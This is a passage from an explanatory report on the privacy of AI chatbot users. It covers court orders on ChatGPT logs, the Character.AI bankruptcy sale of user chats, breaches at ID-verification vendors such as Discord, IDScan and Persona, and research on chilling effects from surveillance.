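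The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement. OpenAI continued to hold some data dating from April to September 2025, stored separately under restricted access.

By then the parties were arguing about a different set of records. The news organisations had wanted 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million, drawn from two years of use. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing names and other identifying details. OpenAI objected publicly that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did.

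Wang refused to reconsider, and Sidney Stein, the district judge, upheld the order in January 2026. The plaintiffs reasonably argued that conversations that don't reproduce any news articles are also evidence, because OpenAI could cite them to show that copying is rare. Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded telephone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. His reasoning is similar to the third-party doctrine, but applied to a private dispute.

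Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because people give chatbots details specific enough to identify them, as Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Someone who discusses an employer, a rare illness and a divorce over several months is nearly as identifiable as if their name were on the transcript. A court order limited who could see the 20 million conversations and what they could do with them, which probably protected users more than removing names did.

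### Are chats with an AI privileged?

What a client tells a lawyer in confidence is privileged, so an opponent can't normally demand it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a businessman accused of fraud had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, without instructions from his lawyers. The FBI seized the reports when it searched his home. He argued that they were privileged, particularly because he had later shared them with his lawyers.

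Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collects their prompts and Claude's answers and may disclose them to others, including the government. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

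The second reason concerns safety measures. A company that monitors for misuse has to tell users that it stores their chats and may pass some to the authorities, and a court can then treat that warning as proof that the chats were never confidential. Describing the monitoring more candidly may therefore weaken users' claims to confidentiality. The policy in Heppner's case also covered training and other kinds of disclosure, so Heppner might have lost even without the safety provisions.

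In the same month, a Michigan court protected a user's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A woman was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the employer demanded what she had produced with ChatGPT. The magistrate judge refused under the work-product rule, which protects papers that people prepare for litigation. A party generally loses that protection by disclosing the papers to an opponent or in a way likely to let an opponent get them. The judge considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person to whom she had disclosed anything. So the two decisions don't directly conflict, although the judges viewed the software quite differently. A person who consults ChatGPT about a possible crime before hiring a lawyer would be unwise to rely on the Michigan ruling.

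Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like conversations with doctors and lawyers. Such a privilege would protect users more than any company's promise to resist demands for data, but it would also keep some good evidence out of court. When federal prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the fire that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited a question he had asked ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. They interpreted it as an attempt to create an innocent explanation, though a frightened man who had dropped a cigarette might have asked the same question.

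Investigators can sometimes obtain a user's conversations without going to the company. In a 2025 Missouri case, police found messages on a student's phone that he had sent to ChatGPT about smashing cars. Shorter retention by OpenAI would not have kept those messages from the police.

### How Character.AI's chats came up for auction

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. Its users talk to invented characters, sometimes for months, and some of the characters had posed as therapists and doctors. At least seven families had sued over suicides or other harm to users' mental health. The company wanted to sell or license substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

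Those assets included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that the company stores every exchange because the product depends on long-running conversations. The company would therefore have kept most of these chats even without safety measures. The case shows what can happen to any stored record, but not how much safety measures add to that risk.

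Some moderation records are for sale too. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, lists IP addresses, location-related metadata and internal risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. Each chat is linked to the user's profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises a release by California's attorney general. A buyer could therefore see what someone wrote and that the company had considered them a risk. Neither source lists documents, selfies or results from age checks, so it is unclear what will happen to them, though an account's recorded age group would clearly be useful to whoever runs the platform next.

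### Could the company sell what it had promised to keep private?

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information, but the policy also allowed it to transfer their data if the business was sold. According to a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, the chatbot told users who asked about privacy that it was "a safe, confidential space". The Trustee called the written policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, as Smalley reports.

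The date of that update matters because US bankruptcy law applies the privacy policy in force on the day a company files. If that policy promises customers that their personal information won't be transferred, the company can sell the information only in line with the promise, or after a court has considered the sale with the help of a consumer privacy ombudsman. A company that expects to fail can therefore weaken its policy before it files, which is presumably why the Trustee wanted the earlier versions and evidence of how the company had told users about the changes.

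The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states kept pressing, and the court then ordered the appointment. On 18 November the Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, who can't veto the sale. She advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), a release from Oregon's justice department. She must also report on the risks and propose protections before any assets change hands, according to a 30 November release from North Carolina's attorney general (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

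Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the 48-page standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. The opening bid for the platform, $10 million in cash plus some liabilities, came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated one day before Character.AI chose it. According to Hong, the firm's proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections or restrict what it could do with the data. The cash came to less than 50 cents per account, counting only US accounts, and the bid also covered the brand, the apps and the models.

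Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned sale. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that Oregon's attorney general argued a buyer would not even have to honour users' requests to delete their data. Saubestre thinks the old policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a new one, but adds that some would agree if offered an incentive. This is more reassuring in theory, but the old policy already allowed disclosure in several circumstances, so it would not restrain the buyer much, and users would have trouble finding out whether the buyer had broken it.

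Character.AI also tried to keep the backer of Smirks and Pangs secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal its investment strategy. Shannon accepted the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

### The result of the auction

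Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million in cash and other consideration in its statement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Shannon still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai hopes to complete them by the end of the month.

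The company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. That is a fair distinction, and many users who have spent months on a character would rather have a new owner than lose everything. But the company's statement describes the buyer's present plans, and the states complained that there were no limits on its later ones.

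In one large concession, the company has agreed not to give Smirks and Pangs the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. How much this protects minors depends on how well Character.AI knows its users' ages. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and no check caught it, the exclusion does not cover their account. The states had also asked the company to exclude any chat that a user wrote while a minor. Without that exclusion, the new owner may receive the conversations of someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18. More age data would help privacy here, because the company could use it to decide which chats to leave out.

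The models are a separate problem because Character.AI trains them on users' conversations and Smirks and Pangs is buying them. In the opinion piece *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that deleting children's chats would not remove what the models learned from them, and that people can sometimes recover personal details from a trained model. The states asked the court to hold back models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited orders in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, made companies destroy models, including a 2022 order against the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss programme for children. Destroying models is a harsh remedy, and a judge trying to get money for creditors has reason to avoid it. Jones asks for at least a review of the company's records, which, according to the states'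 filings, trace where each model's training data came from.

Other bankrupt companies besides Character.AI have found buyers for their records. Smalley mentions the genetic testing firm 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025, and the defunct Spirit Airlines, which Google offered $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training models. Character.AI went bankrupt within five years of its founding in late 2021, and Anthropic may keep a classifier score for longer than that.

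## What have breaches at verification vendors shown?

Verification vendors are an obvious target for thieves because they handle identity documents and images of faces. Thieves took pictures of IDs from the chat platform Discord in 2025 and from the ID-checking firm IDScan in 2026. No public evidence connects either theft to the documents that Persona handles for ChatGPT and Claude. A separate incident at Persona in February 2026 exposed program code but no personal data, and it raised questions about how the company screens people.

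### Discord's appeals queue

Discord asks some users to prove their age. In 2025, users who disputed the result of an age check could appeal by sending a picture of an official ID. EFF (2026) notes that Discord passed these pictures through its general customer support ticketing system. Attackers got into that system, and teiss reports that they took support tickets, some with scans of IDs attached. They then tried to extort a ransom.

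Discord announced the theft on 3 October 2025 and at first mentioned only "a small number" of ID images. Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) reports that within a week Discord had revised this to about 70,000 users. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the attackers may also have obtained names, email and IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. They did not get passwords or ordinary conversations on the platform.

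SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the attackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. Discord told The Record that the numbers in circulation were wrong and part of the extortion attempt. The two sides may have counted different things, since one user can send several photos, but both figures could be right only if the 70,000 users sent an average of almost 30 photos each. Attackers who want a ransom have a reason to exaggerate, and a company in Discord's position has a reason to announce only what it has confirmed.

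The companies also disagree about who lost the data. Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support contractor, and said its vendor had used the photos to review age appeals. 5CA replied on 14 October that none of its systems were involved and that it had "not handled any government-issued IDs for this client", Cyber Daily reports. Its early findings pointed to "human error", according to HotHardware's *Discord Data Breach Plot Thickens As Third-Party Firm Denies It Was Hacked*. Zendesk, another support supplier, told 9to5Mac that its own systems were not compromised (*Discord support breach may have exposed photo IDs for millions of users*).

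All three companies denied that their own systems had been breached, which left users unable to tell who had lost the pictures of their passports. All three denials could be true if someone had obtained the login of a support worker with access to Discord's tickets. That is only a guess, and it would not explain how 5CA could have reviewed age appeals without handling IDs.

The ID documents in Discord's breach had accumulated in its appeals route, not its main age check. That route mostly serves people who believe the check misjudged them. Allen (2025), writing in *Discord Security Incident* on behalf of the scheme that certifies k-ID, one of Discord's age-check vendors, stated that the incident did not involve k-ID and that k-ID never stores ID documents. ChatGPT's age predictor also mistakes some adults for teenagers, but OpenAI sends them to Persona rather than to a general support queue.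 EFF considers Discord's later move to dedicated vendors an improvement.

### IDScan: how many people are in 153 million scans?

On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Nexus, a new search site on the dark web, was selling scans of North American identity documents. The site listed more than 153 million driving licences, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards (Krebs on Security, 2026).

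Nexus did not name the company the scans came from, but Krebs could trace it because the seller had offered Krebs's own Virginia licence as a free sample. The date on the file matched a trip in June 2025. With their permission, he then searched for friends and relatives and found nine, all of whom had travelled on or close to the date on their scan. His mother's licence was timestamped within seconds of his, and they had handed both to a Hertz car rental clerk together. Another researcher had shown his licence at a Las Vegas cannabis shop. Hertz and the shop's owner were both clients of IDScan, a Louisiana firm whose machines scan documents in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light, the same types of images as those on Nexus.

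IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. According to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, the company had instructed search engines not to list the page, which made the notice hard to find. In a later version, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the company says that someone had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September and that the breach affected only one product, VeriScan. It also says it knows of no misuse of the information, but strangers had been selling the documents.

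IDScan estimated in a filing with Illinois's attorney general that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A filing described by Gonzales (2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*) lists 13 million, about a tenth of the number of licences on Nexus.

The number of records for sale was probably real. When Krebs ran an empty search, Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records of all kinds. But one person may have many records, because a regular customer of a cannabis shop may leave a new scan at every visit. If IDScan's estimate is right, each person would have an average of 10 to 12 licence scans on the site. That is plausible for regular customers but hard to believe for people who rent a car once a year. IDScan hasn't explained its method or,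 as Whittaker points out, said whether it has the logs to make a proper count. It also hadn't seen the full collection, because Nexus charged for access, so its figure is best read as a minimum.

IDScan mainly serves physical premises such as car rental desks, gun shops and entertainment venues. Neither Krebs nor Whittaker names an AI service among its clients. The theft is relevant here because the stolen data is very similar to what Persona collects for ID checks on ChatGPT and Claude.

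Stolen scans can also weaken checks elsewhere. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs that people commonly use a state licence as proof of identity when they open a line of credit. The infrared and ultraviolet images show security features that document readers check for, so a forger could copy those features to fool an automated reader. A phone camera can't capture most of them, but a sharp picture of a genuine licence would still help a forger pass an online check. If companies respond to such fraud by asking for more evidence, they will create more records that could be stolen.

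### What Persona exposed

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers announced that they had found source maps for Persona's software on a web domain meant for government work. A source map is a file used to turn the compressed code that a browser downloads back into the readable code that programmers wrote.

One of them, writing as vmfunc (2026), reports finding 2,456 source files in *the watchers, pt. 2*. The code contained 269 possible verification checks, and some went far beyond matching a selfie to a passport, such as searching death records for a person's social security number or checking the user's phone number with a phone company. The code could also compare a selfie with pictures of politicians and report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit.

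Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), writes in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had set up the site twelve days earlier to test a new system, that the domain had never held customer data, and that Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' post. He says the readable code was a clearer version of what any visitor's browser downloads from Persona's dashboard. He also admits that Persona had no clear rule about source maps on test systems and no automatic scan to catch them.

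No passports leaked in this incident, so it did a different kind of harm from the other two. It matters because outsiders got a rare look at what a vendor's software could do, and some of them took those capabilities as evidence that they were being used. DL News reported the allegation that Persona was sending customers' data to FinCEN. The code showed that Persona's software could help a business file reports with FinCEN, but not which of Persona's customers used that function. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, wrote to vmfunc that employees had received violent threats.

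### The watchlist service for OpenAI

The researchers' most important finding about OpenAI rests on public logs, not on the exposed code. When a company obtains a security certificate for a web address, the issuer normally records it in one of these logs. They include certificates for a Persona service called "openai-watchlistdb" going back to November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI publicly disclosed any identity verification requirement.

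Watchlist screening compares a person's details with lists such as those of people under sanctions. Sanctions law forbids American businesses to deal with people on certain lists, which gives them a reason to screen. Song explained that businesses often screen profiles they haven't verified, to get a rough idea of the risk. A user can therefore be screened without having shown a passport.

According to Song, the OpenAI service compares only a name, a birthdate and a country with public sanctions and warning lists. It does not look for politicians, contains no code for comparing faces and stores nothing it receives. But it returns possible matches and details of the comparison, so OpenAI can have a record of the match even if Persona keeps nothing. Song's reply doesn't cover what OpenAI does with that record.

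Song wrote that over 99% of hits across Persona's watchlist and politician screening are false, and that the 20 worst entries produce more than 40% of the false hits. He was describing Persona's customers in general, not OpenAI alone. As with age prediction, most hits are false because the base rate is low, and it is far lower here. Suppose 10 of a service's 10 million users really are under sanctions, and the software finds all 10 but wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,000 innocent users, and 99% of its hits would be false.

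The effect of a false hit on a person depends on the company that receives it. Song says that financial firms block the person from opening an account until someone resolves the match, and that the same person often has this problem at one firm after another. Persona offers those firms a face comparison to clear such people, if the firm and the person both agree. This spares people a delay, but they have to hand over biometric data to correct an error in a check that had used none. Song argues that the feature can only help. Persona says OpenAI doesn't use it.

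Song answered in writing and knew that vmfunc would publish the exchange, which makes a false statement riskier for him. But outsiders can confirm only a few of his and Harris's claims.

| Persona's claim | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| The exposed code is essentially what its dashboard sends to every browser | Largely, by comparing the two |
| The exposed site was a test system without customer data | No, although the researchers' published findings concern code and infrastructure |
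| Persona had no contracts with federal agencies in February 2026 | Partly, because the US government publishes contracts |
| The OpenAI service compares only name, birthdate and country | No |
| The service stores nothing | No, because a service that stores data looks the same from outside |
| The service contains no code for comparing faces | Only with access to its code |
| No OpenAI data go to FinCEN through Persona | No |
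| Over 99% of watchlist and politician hits are false | No |

An independent audit could settle most of these points. By vmfunc's count, Persona fully answered 6 of the researchers' 18 questions and did not answer 9 at all. One open question is whether the police can get data about people who fail a screening, and under what legal process.

### Why long storage makes thefts bigger

A hypothetical vendor that makes 10,000 checks a day and keeps one record of each would hold 70,000 records at any moment if it deleted them after 7 days, and about 11 million if it deleted them after three years. Someone who copied all the records in one breach would get about 156 times as many under the three-year limit, although the vendor would be doing the same work.

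Some intruders stay longer than a day, however. If an intruder stays for D days and copies each new record before the vendor deletes it, the total is 10,000 × (T + D) records. IDScan said it had an intruder for 151 days.

| Time until deletion | Records held at any moment | Records an intruder can copy in 151 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Almost none | 1.5 million |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 1.6 million |
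| 1 year | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |
| 3 years | 11 million | 12.5 million |

Fast deletion still helps against a thief who keeps collecting data over time, but much less, so a vendor also has to detect intruders quickly. IDScan learned of its intruder only around 1 September, partly through information from the FBI. The number of licences on Nexus had grown by almost 400,000 in the previous 24 hours.

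The scan of Krebs's own licence was from June 2025, and IDScan says the intruder arrived in April 2026. If that is right, the intruder could take the scan only because IDScan had kept it for at least nine months after a car rental. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. If they were telling the truth, IDScan failed to notice them for far longer than it has admitted.

According to company documentation cited in Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026), IDScan keeps new customers' records in its cloud by default, and customers on the cheapest plan can't change this. Only the more expensive plans let them erase scans on a schedule or store nothing. Customers therefore have to pay more to reduce the risk to the people whose IDs they scan, who have no say in which plan is used.

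The same article describes a survey of 26 vendors by The Industry Group, which tracks firms that make ID-scanning products. Ten of the vendors publish nothing about how long they keep ID images. Craig Keefner, an analyst at the group, blames a habit of archiving scans when the business only needs a yes or a no. A yes or a no is enough for someone checking ages at a door. A vendor that wants to recognise a forged document when it is used again, or to reconsider a mistaken rejection, has a better reason to keep some data for a while, but not to keep everything indefinitely.

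Persona is stricter than IDScan, if Song's replies are accurate. He said Persona deletes most data immediately after a check, no customer may keep data there for longer than three years, and OpenAI's limit is one year. For age checks, he said Persona schedules deletion as soon as the check is complete, whereas OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deletion may take up to seven days.

### Many customers, one vendor

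Keefner estimates that IDScan had roughly 4,000 customers and scanned more than 22 million documents a month with about 120 staff worldwide. An attacker who got into its cloud could reach data from Hertz, the cannabis shops and the banks without breaking into each one. Persona is in a similar position because it serves OpenAI, Anthropic and many other companies. It also ran a trial for Discord, which Discord ended in February.

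Concentration has advantages too. A specialist can afford better security than most of its customers, and Discord's general ticketing system shows how badly a service can protect documents when it handles them as ordinary support requests. A specialist can also store each customer's data separately, so that an intruder gets only one set at a time. But when a vendor has many customers, one theft can reveal several parts of a user's life. The scans on Nexus had dates and times, and some of the cards were from cannabis dispensaries, so a buyer could learn where someone had been as well as what they looked like.

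Outsourcing also makes it harder to know which company is keeping which data. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan still listed as a client, told Krebs that it had stopped being one in February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts. If a company and its vendor can disagree about this, a customer has little chance of finding out. AI companies that use Persona at least name it to the people they send there.

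### Why nobody can reissue a face

A bank can replace a leaked card number, and a state can sometimes change a licence number, but no authority can replace the face or date of birth on a stolen ID scan. The problem predates AI chatbots. In 2019, an unencrypted biometric database belonging to the security firm Suprema was found open to the internet. Senator Mark Warner then described such data as "impossible to reset", Biometric Update reported at the time. Suprema said that nobody appeared to have downloaded anything sensitive.

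In November 2025, by contrast, OpenAI announced that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a firm that analysed visits to the website where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. It did not include chats, passwords, payment details or government IDs, because OpenAI had not sent them to Mixpanel. Victims had to watch out for convincing fake emails, and they could change their email address if they wanted to.

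A stolen face template is of limited use by itself. Suppose someone steals only the template of Ines, the invented network engineer. The thief can't log in with it, because an identity check computes a fresh template from a live picture. Another vendor's software normally can't use it either, because separately trained networks give the numbers different meanings. And without her name, the numbers don't show whose face they describe.

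If the thief has access to the same software, they can also compute templates from photographs on social media and look for one that closely matches hers. A match may reveal her name or turn up pictures that she posted under a false one. With that access, they can also try to rebuild her face from the template. Researchers have trained neural networks to turn templates back into pictures, some of them good enough to deceive the matching software. A rebuilt face would still have to get past the liveness check.

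Vendors can limit this by encrypting the templates, or by scrambling them with a secret key and changing the key after a theft, so that the stolen versions no longer match anything in the vendor's own systems. But Ines still has the same face, so a thief with an unscrambled template and a copy of the old software can use them to recognise her for years, although less reliably as she ages.

A stolen picture is worse than a stolen template because anyone can run it through any face-matching software. Ines's face may well be on her employer's website already, so a thief would learn little from the picture alone. The scans from IDScan were dangerous because they linked the face to a legal name and a home address. Baldwin, the Cybera researcher, mentions people who have fled domestic violence and people in witness protection. They may have changed their name and moved, but they can't change their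 appearance enough to defeat modern face matching, and a recent licence may show their new name and address.

### Congress questions the vendors

On 23 November 2026 six members of Congress from both parties wrote to the heads of the identity verification companies Persona, IDScan, CLEAR, ID.me and Intellicheck. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues press ID verification companies on data privacy practices* (2026) quotes the members' advice to limit the "retention, collection, and sharing" of personal information where possible. The members also wanted the companies to look for weaknesses in their own systems and to adopt "zero-trust" designs, which check every request for access, even those from inside the network.

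The lawmakers considered the matter urgent partly because criminals can use AI to find and exploit flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about. They also worried about spies. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Nexus had offered scans of documents belonging to senior military and intelligence officials. A foreign government could combine these with commercial data to work out how the officials behave.

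In their letter, the lawmakers asked the five companies to explain how they handle and secure the data they gather on Americans, and to disclose any sale of it, any sharing with outside firms, and any breach in the past year that exposed government IDs. Otto (2026), in *Bipartisan lawmakers press ID verification companies on Nexus breach*, collected the public responses up to 2 December. CLEAR said its members can delete their data at any time and that it does not sell biometric or sensitive personal data. ID.me said it never sells, rents or trades users' personal information. Neither company said in those comments how long it keeps an ID image if nobody asks for its deletion, or whether it had had a breach. IDScan and Intellicheck did not respond to Otto.

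Persona declined to comment. In his February emails, Song had already covered part of what the lawmakers wanted to know, including the three-year limit on storage. If that limit applies to every customer, as he said, Persona could keep a Claude user's passport image for Anthropic for at most three years. Anthropic has not published its own retention period.

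## Does being watched change what people ask?

Thefts, lawsuits and police referrals affect people whose records exist, but surveillance can also affect people who leave no record because they decided not to ask. A man who wonders whether his drinking has become dangerous may keep the question to himself if he thinks strangers will read it. Logs don't include unasked questions, so researchers have to infer them from changes in what people do ask. The best evidence, from Wikipedia and web searches, suggests that lawful reading and searching on sensitive subjects fell modestly after news of government monitoring. The evidence on chatbots is much thinner.

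### Silence and conformity

In 1978 Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, gave the classic account of chilling effects. He argued that because laws can be vague and courts make mistakes, people avoid some lawful speech to be safe. Monitoring that stops a fraudster from writing scam emails with ChatGPT is working as intended, but if it also stops a novelist from asking how a poison works, that is a chilling effect. Solove later extended the idea from punishment to surveillance, arguing that people also hold back for fear of embarrassment, identity theft or being labelled deviant. He compares the result to pollution, which harms a whole society.

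*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) recounts how courts and scholars have long doubted that the effect is real or large. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the US Army's files on civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm. The Court relied on that ruling in 2013 to dismiss a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Schauer himself thought the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable".

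Jonathon Penney, also a legal scholar, has since proposed a rival theory in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). Penney argues that people who are unsure what is allowed follow the social norm. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they say what they think others expect. Suppose Ines, the invented network engineer, is nervous about asking Claude how a strain of ransomware spreads. Under the older theory, she doesn't ask. Penney would expect her to ask for general advice on network security instead and get a blander answer, so a researcher who only counted questions about security would see no change.

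There is some experimental evidence that being watched changes what people say. Kaminski and Witnov, in *The Conforming Effect*, draw on social psychology to argue that watched people move towards what they take to be the group's norms, even without noticing. In experiments in 2021 and 2023, reported in *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025), Americans who knew that their answers might be published expressed less conservative views on gender and race. But publication exposes people to the judgement of everyone they know, while a classifier's score normally stays inside a company.

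### What would count as evidence

To show that awareness of monitoring reduces lawful, sensitive inquiry, a researcher needs a record of what people did, a moment when their awareness changed, and a comparison with topics people don't mind being seen reading about. Chatbots complicate this because they refuse some requests. If Claude keeps refusing questions about ransomware, people may stop asking them because it is pointless, whether or not they feel watched.

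In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so any sudden change in behaviour would have come from the publicity.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

Penney's 2016 study took 48 Wikipedia articles, including those on Hamas and ammonium nitrate, that matched terrorism-related terms on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He recorded their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted a model of this form:

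views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

Here β₂ measures the immediate change and β₃ the change in the monthly trend. Penney left the Hamas article out of his main results because wars in Gaza had raised its views from about 72,000 in a normal month to 1.2 million in July 2014. Views of the other 47 articles immediately fell by 693,617, or just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092.

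Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% in the same month, so much of the immediate fall had nothing to do with terrorism. Surveillance could explain the remaining 10 percentage points or so. News reports such as Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* gave the fall as almost 30%, close to Penney's first estimate, which he made before leaving out Hamas or allowing for the general decline.

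Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which he expected to attract similar readers without worrying them. He also corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's.

| Articles | Immediate fall | Immediate fall after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism (30) | 26% | 25% |
| Domestic security (23) | 19% | 7% |

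The gap between the groups is therefore 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on the method. Penney describes the 19% fall as statistically insignificant in his text, but he marks it as significant in his appendix, with a p-value of 0.010. It becomes insignificant only after the correction. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by 2%, which supports his interpretation.

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. Penney also couldn't tell which countries the readers were in, or whether they had read about the same subjects elsewhere. The study is good evidence of a change specific to sensitive articles, but a weak guide to its size.

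### Search terms

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked at Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term, saying for example how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or a friend. The researchers then estimated:

V = β × (S × P) + γ + θ + δ + error

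V is the search volume for a term in one country and week, S is the term's sensitivity, and P is 1 after the disclosures and 0 before. The parameters γ, θ and δ account for each search term's usual popularity, differences between countries, and changes that affect all searches in a given week. So β shows whether sensitive terms lost more traffic than the others.

After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, Google searches for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. When Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had come in June 2012, they found no such effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Searches for personally sensitive terms also fell outside the United States, but there was no measurable drop among Americans. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker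 gives "anthrax" as an example of a term that might cause trouble with the government and "eating disorder" as an example of a personally sensitive one. She also says she had expected to find no effect.

The size of the effect is again uncertain. An earlier version of the study put the American fall at about 5%. Google publishes search volume as an index from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can convert either figure into a number of searches. The government's list included harmless words such as "agriculture", and the terms on it averaged only 1.62 out of 5 when rated for trouble with the government. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA* (2014) called the claim that Americans had stopped using forbidden words a "wild exaggeration", but accepted that there was a small but definite change.

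### Signs that little changed

Other measures show hardly any reaction to the same disclosures. Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked American web users' Bing searches, visits to privacy-related pages and use of privacy tools from May 2013 to January 2014. In the week after the news, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches about the baby by 1.5 points in a day. Use of Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits, rose by up to 10% between the third and fifth weeks, then returned to its earlier level. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week, then fell below their original level even though newspapers kept reporting on surveillance.

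People may overreport how often they protect themselves. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a Pew survey in which 30% of American adults said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Preibusch's data wouldn't show some of those steps, such as avoiding certain words, but it should have shown if many people had started using privacy tools and kept using them.

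People who believe they are being watched don't always change their behaviour. Sidhu (2007) surveyed Muslim Americans, a group with more reason than most to worry about surveillance. Most believed the government monitored what they did online, but most also reported no change in their behaviour. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit a change, and others may not have noticed one, as Kaminski and Witnov would predict.

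Preibusch's results can be reconciled with the Wikipedia and search studies, because avoiding a subject is easier than installing software. A reader who does not care enough about privacy to look for Tor might still skip an article about explosives. The results are harder to reconcile with the lasting decline that Penney found. If the public lost interest in surveillance within weeks, it would be odd for fear of it to keep reducing traffic for another year.

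### What people say they would do

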